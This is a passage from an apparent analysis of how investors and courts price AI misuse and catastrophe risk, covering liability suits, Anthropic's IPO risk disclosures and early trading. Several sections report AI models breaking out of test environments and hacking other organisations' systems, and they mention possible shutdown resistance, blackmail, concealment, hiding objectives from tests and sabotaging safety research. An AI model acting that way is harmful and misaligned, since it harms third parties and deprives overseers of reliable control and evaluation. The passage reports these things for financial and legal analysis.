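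This kind of liability generally covers products, not services. If a court treated a model like a power tool, the hospital could sue on this basis, but if the court treated it like a consultant giving advice, the hospital would probably have to prove negligence. Anthropic told investors it is unclear whether the law will treat AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) as products, services or something else, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents*.

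A developer can also argue that a model's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at an early stage in May 2025 and let product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app go ahead. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling. The argument seems stronger for a model that writes an essay than for one that runs commands to lock a hospital's records. Online platforms have a separate immunity for what their users post. Wang and Godoy noted in *Anthropic affirme que les agents d'IA incontrôlés représentent un risque juridique incertain* that this immunity has begun to weaken as claimants argue that platforms are defective products, and that AI systems may not receive it.

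The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the third party's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Only individuals can claim, so an injured patient could use the directive but a hospital company could not. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025.

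### When an agent causes the harm

An agent can cause harm without a criminal instructing it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Anthropic's examples include deleting data and making unauthorised financial transactions. The company considers it unsettled whether courts would apply negligence or strict liability, which requires no carelessness, to such cases, and whether an agent's actions can legally bind the customer who deployed it.

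Developers try to limit this exposure by contract. Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for an agent, the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and the agent deletes records that cost $50 million to restore. If the cap holds, the developer owes at most $2 million and the customer bears the rest. If a court refuses to apply it, the developer could owe the full $50 million. Courts in many states will not enforce such a limit for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and a claimant could argue that releasing an agent after repeated warnings amounts to either.

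Anthropic told investors that its contractual limits might be unenforceable or inadequate against claims over autonomous actions, Wang and Godoy reported. The summary of risks in its S-1 includes a shorter warning that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

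Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave his own view in September 2026. He rejected the idea of humanlike agents that escape all control, and suggested that only the developers or the users who instruct the agents would be responsible for harm. He acknowledged that new questions arise when someone uses such a tool and it behaves unexpectedly. His remarks don't bind the courts, and they don't settle how to divide liability between developer and user, which is what the developer's financiers most need to know.

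Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Courts may soon have to apply these rules to OpenAI. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported at the end of September that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. OpenAI was running the agents itself in the Hugging Face attack, so it could not blame a criminal customer. Investors would therefore learn more from a ruling against OpenAI about liability for accidents during testing than about liability for downstream misuse.

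### The suits over self-harm and violence

In November 2025, individuals and families filed seven suits against OpenAI in California over harm to ChatGPT's own users. The plaintiffs allege negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and product liability, and say that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model without adequate safety measures, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs also asked the state's courts to coordinate the cases. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, whose early rulings can affect the settlement value of all of them.

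A suit from Connecticut is closer to the hospital case, because the victim was not the user. The estate of an 83-year-old woman claims that ChatGPT contributed to the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. The estate will have to persuade the court that the killing did not break the chain of causation. The estate has also sued Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, but because of limited liability it would have to show that Microsoft itself did something wrong.

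State governments have other legal tools. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children by giving information to school shooters, offering guidance on self-harm and addicting young users. The state relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices as well as on judge-made law. A deception claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the state has to show that OpenAI misled consumers but not that ChatGPT caused a particular shooting. In September, Florida also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

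Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Hindustan Times gives no figure for the penalties. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to one plaintiff in a social media case against Meta and YouTube, which gives an idea of what a single victim might receive. Seven awards of that size would total $42 million, which a large developer could easily pay, but a thousand would total $6 billion.

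### A lawsuit over a catastrophe that has not happened

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. They allege that the developers knowingly created technology that could cause a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the complaint: "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems."

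The groups rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports their argument that the developers violate state policies of promoting safe AI development, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety. The groups use the developers' own statements as evidence, including Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

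Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under section 17200. They can seek the return of money they lost and an injunction, a court order to stop the unlawful conduct, but they must first show that they lost money or property themselves. That is hard for groups worried mainly about a future disaster. If they succeeded, the injunction would prohibit the defendants from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models and would ban work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

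An injunction could cost shareholders far more than most damages awards. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion company, slowing growth by one percentage point would reduce the company's value by a fifth, or $200 billion. If the suit had a 2% chance of causing that slowdown, the expected loss would be $4 billion.

Two earlier suits suggest that the chance is small. In 2023, anonymous plaintiffs cited a "catastrophic risk to humanity" and asked a federal court to temporarily freeze OpenAI's development, Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported. A Hawaii resident later sought an order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved it had proper safety measures. OpenAI responded that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, the plaintiff wrote in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. OpenAI has kept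 releasing models since both suits. The new defendants can make the same political-question argument, although the coalition has more evidence, including the July attack.

The suit did not prevent a successful listing. The offering price of $83 was above Anthropic's projected range of $70 to $78, according to the reporter Andrew Moran. Investors may have dismissed the suit, or they may have discounted an even higher valuation because of it.

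### Harms that already have a price

Copyright claims have produced a liability that financiers can measure. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion plus interest over books it allegedly used to train its models, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic had paid $300 million during 2025 and recorded the other $1.2 billion as a current liability at the end of June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss when it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. A possible future claim by a hospital meets neither condition, so it does not appear on the balance sheet.

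Copyright risk is easier to price, partly because the developer made the copies itself and the owners are known. US law also lets owners claim a set range of damages for each work without proving what they lost. Music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is about $150,000 a song, the most the law allows for wilful infringement. The music cases are at an early stage and Anthropic disputes the claims, but an investor can estimate the loss by multiplying the number of songs by a likely award. Investors have no comparable figures for cyberattacks. Anthropic could also afford its settlement with book authors, which was less than 1% of its valuation at the time, as one lawyer observed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright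 Settlement*.

Fines can have a known maximum as well. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If that were its turnover for a full year, the maximum would be about $1 billion. On Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, it would be about $6 billion. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include misuse. But the maximum doesn't depend on the damage, and the Commission can fine a developer only for neglecting its duties, whether or not anyone has misused its model.

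Meta's settlement with US states is a better guide to how a company can end up paying for harm to the public. Twenty-nine states jointly sued the company in 2023, alleging that it had deliberately designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. In August 2026, during the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, subject to court approval, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The base payment is $12.7 billion, and the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar deals, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026).

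Meta can afford the settlement more easily than the headline total suggests. If it paid the base amount in ten equal yearly instalments, each would be about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue, and together they would be worth about $9.8 billion today at a 5% discount rate. Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been relieved that the deal was not worse, since New Mexico had already won $942 million from Meta in its own case. The total Meta will pay remains uncertain, because Florida refused to join the settlement and some 1,200 school district cases were still active.

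The Meta case resembles the self-harm suits against OpenAI more than it resembles an AI-assisted cyberattack, because the states blamed features that Meta had built and their case did not involve a criminal who had broken Meta's rules. The case shows that a company can have to pay for harm to the public that its accounts once left out, but it does not show that courts will treat misuse by criminals the same way.

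### Can courts assign the cost afterwards?

One explanation for a low price is that none of the developer's financiers would bear the damages from misuse. The criminal is responsible but can't pay, the victims can't prove their case against the developer, and the contract caps what customers can recover. If all of this were certain, financiers would be right to charge nothing for damages, though they might still charge for the risk of lost sales or a government-ordered shutdown.

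It isn't certain that a developer would have to pay, and courts can decide this after the harm has happened. A new statute usually applies only to later conduct, but when a court interprets existing law, the ruling usually covers earlier conduct too. A ruling in 2030 could therefore make a developer pay for harm done with a model it released in 2026, provided the victims had sued in time. Claims over other people's misuse can be expensive. In 2021 three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims that they had ignored signs of opioid abuse, although doctors had prescribed the drugs and other people had misused them.

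The law can also change in the developer's favour. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, rejecting the state's use of public nuisance law. In 2005, Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. AI developers could seek similar protection, and an administration that wants to stay ahead of China might support it.

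Possible future liability reduces what a company is worth today, but delay makes the reduction small. Suppose an investor in 2016 had seen a 20% chance that Meta would owe $18 billion in ten years. At a required return of 10% a year, the investor should have deducted only about $1.4 billion from a company worth hundreds of billions. In the hospital case, the effect would also be tiny for a company the size of Anthropic. If a court ruling raised the chance of holding the developer responsible from 20% to 60%, the developer's expected damages would rise from $10 million to $30 million a year.

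A ruling would matter more if many victims' claims depended on it. Suppose a developer faces 50 claims of $1 billion each, and each has a 20% chance of success. The expected loss is $10 billion. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $2.8 billion. If they all depend on one legal question, the developer will owe either nothing or $50 billion, and the standard deviation is $20 billion. With λ at 0.1, as in the earlier formula, the risk premium rises from about $280 million to $2 billion. Unsettled law therefore gives financiers a reason to charge more than the expected loss, up to the point where the developer could not pay.

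## What do developers tell investors about these risks?

Financiers depend on developers for information about these risks because the best evidence of what a model can do comes from the developer's own tests. A developer that sells shares to the American public must describe its risks in writing, and buyers can sue if the description misleads them. Anthropic published its description in its registration statement on 26 October 2026.

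### What US law requires

A risk factor is a statement in a securities filing of something that could harm the investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to list material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would want to know about. Companies must explain how each risk affects them and put generic risks at the end. If the list runs past 15 pages, they must add a summary of no more than two pages. They don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost.

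In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Basic, an industrial company, had falsely denied being in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the deal sued. Basic argued that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed. Under its test, an unlikely merger can be material if it would transform the company.

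The same test applies to catastrophes. In the earlier example, a 0.5% yearly chance of losing a $1 trillion company was an expected loss of $5 billion a year, which is clearly material. The hospital attack was much more likely, but expected damages were only $10 million a year, so a developer of that size might not have to mention it. Extinction itself gives a purely selfish investor no reason to prefer one company to another, but fear of it can have material effects on a company by leading to new regulation or driving away staff and customers.

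Companies have a strong incentive to list too many risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document. Suppose a company sells one billion shares at $80, and the price falls to $50 after an accident exposes a danger it hadn't disclosed. Buyers could claim up to $30 billion, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. If leaving out the warning created even a 0.1% chance of that judgment, the expected cost would be $30 million, far more than the legal fees for adding it.

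Companies take less legal risk when they leave something out of the annual reports they file after listing than when they leave it out of their offering documents. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject, though they can still sue over half-truths. Congress has also given listed companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in initial offerings. Anthropic therefore had more reason to write a long list of risks in October than Microsoft has in its annual report.

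A risk warning can be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue Alphabet on this basis, because it had described security failures as a future risk when its managers allegedly knew about a flaw in the Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Since that case, lawyers drafting risk sections have had good reason to write that something "has happened and may happen again".

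### Misuse in Anthropic's filing

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's registration statement. In the September draft, they took up about 80 of 261 pages, compared with 48 for the description of the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX's risk factors took up about 38 of 277 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports 69,800 words for Anthropic's section and 15,600 for the one in Meta's offering documents. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business problems, so its length alone doesn't show how seriously the company treats catastrophe.

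Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of future models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It did not tell them how much easier the models make developing such weapons, which an investor would need to know to estimate the hazard rate.

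Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned about "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" and noted that criminals had already used AI to find weaknesses and avoid detection. Anthropic added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Its account of the Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code gives investors an actual case of downstream misuse, with a date and an approximate number of targets.

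Anthropic has guardrails and programmes that restrict some capabilities to trusted users, but it also conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them, Hindustan Times reported. The attacker in the hospital example first had to defeat the model's safeguards, which Anthropic has told investors is possible.

### Models that resist, hide and improve themselves

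Some of the warnings concern harm that no outsider intends. Mills reported that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to escape oversight. But the owners of those systems still suffered a break-in by models that Anthropic itself was running.

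The company also warned that models might "resist shutdown", conceal or manipulate information, or do something resembling blackmail to keep themselves running. Mills reported that AI models, including Anthropic's, have already behaved in some of these ways. Anthropic has produced such behaviour in controlled tests, which show that models are capable of it but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

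The passage about testing may be the most troubling for anyone trying to price the risk. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in the September draft. It added that abilities can appear unexpectedly during training and go unnoticed until after release. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the October filing that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline.

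Doubt about a developer's safety tests affects both the risk premium and the expected loss. Suppose the tests suggest a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. If an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model's behavior during testing was misleading, and that the true figure is then 2%, the investor's overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. This makes the expected loss almost five times what the test results alone would suggest.

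Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its research, including research on safety. The company warned that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways people don't intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported. AI research could also advance faster than Anthropic can evaluate and protect new models.

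The company cannot easily slow down to avoid this, because it believes it must keep releasing models to stay at the frontier. thezvi reads the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, the source of this risk is also a source of the growth that shareholders are paying for.

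In a sentence of about 60 words, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and operate it with appropriate safeguards. thezvi complained that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic reports the concern without stating how far it agrees. It also makes the danger depend on inadequate safeguards, without connecting this to its admission in another passage that its own safeguards are incomplete.

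### The missing numbers

Anthropic gave precise figures for its direct exposures, such as its computing contracts and its settlement with authors, but none of the widely quoted passages on misuse or catastrophe contains a probability, a range of losses or a worked scenario. This is partly because US regulations require most listed companies to quantify market risk, such as the effect of a change in interest rates, but have no similar requirement for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

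People at Anthropic have given numbers elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan noted. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put it at more than 10% within a decade, Hindustan Times reported. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's figure is a hazard rate of at least 1.05% a year. Under the formula from the second section, the same rate for a disaster that destroyed one company but left the economy intact would lower that company's value by about a fifth. The formula doesn't apply to extinction, but the calculation shows how much a published number could affect a valuation.

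A company has reasons to leave numerical estimates of these risks out of a filing. The estimates would be guesses, and Anthropic has warned that its tests may become less reliable. A plaintiff could also use the estimates to help prove negligence.

A company can count what it spends on safety. Anthropic's September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave no figure for the cost. That same month, the company disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Investors can't work out a safety budget from this figure, because it covers one week and leaves out salaries and the computing power used to serve customers. It also doesn't show whether more spending would have reduced the risk, which both a court and a far-sighted shareholder would want to know.

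### What Anthropic publishes for safety specialists

Anthropic also publishes risk reports for researchers, officials and the public under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In its report on the Mythos Preview model, for example, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The company also admitted in that report to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but it judged that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models and that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risk. A lender with a ten-year loan could learn more from this admission than from the sentence about existential risk, because it identifies weaknesses that Anthropic has to fix before it builds its next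 products.

An earlier report from Anthropic shows how the company argues for a low rating on one of its threat models, sabotage by the AI itself. Anthropic first considered what to expect given experience with previous models and the incentives in training. It then examined its tests, which had found no dangerous, consistent hidden goals. Finally, it argued that the models could not have undermined those tests, partly because the models were unreliable at complex tasks. Because the steps are set out separately, a reader can see where the argument could fail. The last step depends partly on the models being unreliable, which developers have a commercial reason to fix.

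An investor who read both documents would still struggle to price the risk, because "very low" could mean 0.01% or 0.5% a year. For the $1 trillion company in the second section, the lower figure reduces the value by $2.5 billion and the higher one by $111 billion.

The legal consequences of an error also differ. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Share buyers might also sue over a misleading safety report under the general anti-fraud rule, but they would have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Both expose a company to far less liability than a Section 11 claim over a $100 billion offering. Anthropic therefore faces the greatest liability for its registration statement, which described catastrophic risk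 less systematically than its safety reports.

### How other developers describe the danger

SpaceX is the fairest comparison because it also wrote its risk factors for an initial offering. It warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. It associated these modes with harms including explicit images made without consent, misinformation and copyright infringement, and expected them to hurt the company through reputational damage, regulatory action and lawsuits. SpaceX also warned in an April draft that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported. Regulators were already paying attention to these cases of misuse when SpaceX described them.

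In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX describes physical disasters in more detail when it discusses rockets. It explains that its reusable vehicles will fly over populated land and could break up, go out of control or drop debris on people, and it links such an accident to legal liability and a loss of reputation. On cyberattacks, SpaceX presents itself mainly as a possible victim, warning that attackers may use AI to get into its systems. If an attacker used Grok against a hospital, SpaceX's exposure would be indirect.

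The larger technology companies have usually described AI risk in general terms. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2024 that unintended uses of its AI tools could affect human rights, privacy and employment, and lead to lawsuits, reputational harm and closer regulation. Microsoft warned in its report for the year to June 2024 that poor AI practices could harm individuals, customers or society. Meta's list of risks for 2024 included harmful content, misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity, while Amazon discussed AI mainly in relation to competition, costs and regulation. Phrases such as "harm society" could include a biological attack, but an investor would not learn from them that a model might help someone carry one out.

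These companies may see less danger, or they may have less reason to write about it. Omissions are less risky in an annual report, and the same loss would be a smaller share of a bigger company's value. The comparison therefore can't show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than Google's.

OpenAI has not published a risk section for investors. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, which lets the SEC review a draft in private. Altman later said the company would not go public that year. Private investors can demand information before they put in money, but outsiders can't see what they asked for or what OpenAI told them.

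Developers that list their shares take on further disclosure duties, but these are poorly suited to misuse. A listed US company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The rule covers incidents that compromise the company's own systems or data. If an attacker used a listed developer's model to lock a hospital network's records, a listed hospital company might have to report the attack, but the developer would not have to do so merely because its model was used. The developer would have to disclose later effects, such as a material lawsuit, in its regular reports.

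### Warning investors or protecting the company

Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thinks disclosure works as intended. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the rules make companies describe their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. The State of AI, a news site, says that talk about existential risk used to do Anthropic little harm and helped its image as the careful developer. A prospectus is different because managers are legally liable for what they say in it, and its readers are deciding whether to buy.

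But companies are mainly liable under Section 11 for telling investors too little. A company that exaggerates a danger is seldom sued, because investors don't lose money when a disaster doesn't happen. Liability therefore makes it more credible that Anthropic has not knowingly hidden an important risk, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic considers every listed risk likely or could tell investors which ones matter most.

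Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. These lists also offer some legal protection, because courts are more willing to excuse a forecast that proves wrong if specific warnings came with it. Anthropic's long list of risks therefore helps to defend its forecast that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, criticised the industry's public calls for caution, which he thought were meant to win over investors before the listings.

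Both views can be right about different paragraphs. When a company warns that harm from its products could damage its reputation, an investor learns almost nothing, since any manufacturer could write the same. An investor learns more from a report that a model took over an administrator's account, because it describes a specific failure and a competitor could not copy the text. Before the filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock risk factor in which a company gave "no guarantee" that its products would not cause civilisation to collapse. Anthropic's actual sentence is more restrained, but it would not help an investor estimate a loss any better.

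Even the useful paragraphs may have contained little that was new to investors. Anthropic had already announced break-ins by its models during the summer, and its leaders had talked about catastrophic risk for years. If investors had taken this into account before October, the filing would not have changed the price.

Some investors read the safety warnings as business warnings. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" means for a developer's ability to grow. An investor who thinks this way may price in delayed releases and lost customers but ignore the people a misused model would hurt.

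### Does the wording predict anything?

Researchers have studied risk factors closely since 2005, when the SEC began requiring them in annual reports. Critics expected companies to copy one another's warnings. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) tested this by counting words associated with several kinds of risk, including financial, legal and tax. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds they faced. When a company disclosed more than its characteristics would predict, its shares afterwards tended to be more volatile and to move more with the market. Investors therefore seemed to use the text, although an outside event could have caused both the longer warning and the volatility.

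Specific wording seems to matter more than length. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. When reports had more of these details, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. By that standard, Anthropic's account of the September 2025 attack should be more useful to investors than its longer general warnings.

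Investors can also miss what a company has written. *Lazy Prices*, by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), compares each company's reports with its own earlier ones, using US filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording later had lower returns than those that kept it, and changes to the risk section predicted returns especially well. Buying shares in the companies that kept their wording and shorting those that changed it would have earned up to 1.88% a month, after adjusting for common sources of risk. Prices hardly moved when the reports came out, so investors apparently took months to absorb information that was already public.

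Other evidence suggests that the warnings have become less useful. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) examined warnings about companies' access to finance. Markets reacted much less to unexpected warnings after the 2008 financial crisis than before it, and the warnings also matched companies' actual condition less closely. One explanation is that companies added warnings for fear of lawsuits, whether or not they needed them. That incentive is even stronger in a prospectus.

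The closest parallel to AI misuse comes from research on hacking. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca, Michaely and Weber, 2023) scored companies by how closely their risk warnings resembled those that other companies had published before a major cyberattack. Companies with high scores were more likely to suffer an attack later. Their shares also earned up to 8.3% a year more than those of other companies, but did worse when concern about cyberattacks rose. This pattern is consistent with a risk premium, and suggests that investors can demand higher returns for the risk of a rare event even when companies describe it only in words.

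The method can't yet work for catastrophic misuse. The researchers learned which warnings preceded attacks by studying companies that had suffered them. Those attacks hit the companies' own systems, so shareholders bore much of the cost directly. No frontier developer has caused a mass-casualty event, and the victims of one would mostly be people unconnected to the company. Researchers could more easily study smaller incidents, such as break-ins by AI agents and attacks that criminals carry out with a developer's model, if companies reported them consistently. Investors will be able to see which of its warnings Anthropic has changed when it files its first annual report, due in 2027.

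## Do share prices respond to these risks?

Few investors who talk publicly about catastrophic AI risk treat it as a reason to pay less for a developer's shares. In September 2026, soon after people at Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity, a reporter asked S&P analyst Naveen Sarma whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma said "No" and added that the question doesn't necessarily come up in meetings, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*.

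A purely selfish investor has good reason to ignore the risk of extinction, but not the risk of a catastrophe that destroys one developer while the economy survives. Sarma doesn't distinguish between these two risks in the answer.

### What investors and analysts look at

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that investors focus on how much revenue developers could earn. He said the danger may even help developers, because companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves if it makes attacks easier. He also thought the attention suited a company about to pitch its shares to investors.

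Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries more about an operational or security failure like CrowdStrike's. In July 2024, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and its shares lost about a third of their value over the next few weeks. The update harmed paying customers, so Malek's example doesn't cover harm to people who aren't customers.

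The investor Paul Kedrosky reported a different fear, that warnings of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in the developers and dilute other shareholders. Investors with this fear would respond to the warnings even if they didn't believe them.

Fund managers could still be examining catastrophic risk without discussing it with reporters, but Angelo Calvello, a pension fund trustee who writes a column for Institutional Investor, doubts it. He claims that almost no private fund manager has to tell its own investors whether it checked a developer's safety practices before investing. He offers no survey to support this, but he identifies a real difference from lending. Investors who lend demand audited accounts and contract terms that take effect when a borrower gets into trouble, but investors have no equivalent for a model that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend.

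Calvello wants investors to ask who outside the company can verify its controls, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a deployment. Owners of listed shares can also press managers directly and vote, although at Anthropic the founders can outvote them. Calvello calls the risk "unpriced", which goes further than his evidence, because an investor could take 10% off a valuation for unknown dangers without asking the company anything.

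Analysts' published price targets show no obvious deduction of this kind. By early December, 13 analysts recommended buying Anthropic and three recommended holding it, with an average target of $144.38 a share, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. This automated summary lists valuation and spending as the key risks, and cites an estimate that Anthropic needs revenue of roughly $1 trillion within a decade to justify its price. Sales would have to grow about 39% a year from the past year's total of about $37.5 billion. The summary does not mention misuse, though the analysts' full reports may discuss it.

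Some analysts may deduct for catastrophe, but their price targets vary too widely for a reader to detect it. HSBC's target is $90 and Arete Research's is $300, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Reaches New 1-Year High*. The 11% discount in the second section's example would lower the average target by only about $16.

### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Investors ordered more than $500 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The company initially sold about $81 billion. Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so real demand was probably smaller than the orders. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to charge more than it had projected, less than a month after it published its warnings about catastrophe.

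Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. On 24 November, their fourth day of trading, they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*), more than a quarter below the first day's opening price.

Commentators mostly blamed ordinary causes for the fall. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists a wider fall in technology shares, a valuation of about 40 times annual sales and the cost of data centres, which rising interest rates could increase. It also names share sales by insiders and competition from cheaper open-weight models as risks to the price. Mint mentions public scrutiny of AI safety only as background. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that the reason for the day's fall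 was not immediately clear.

The fall didn't last. Anthropic closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 4%*, up 30% in three trading days. On 3 December it traded at about $121. Nobody had shown in the meantime that Claude was safer or that courts would treat Anthropic more leniently.

### How an event study works

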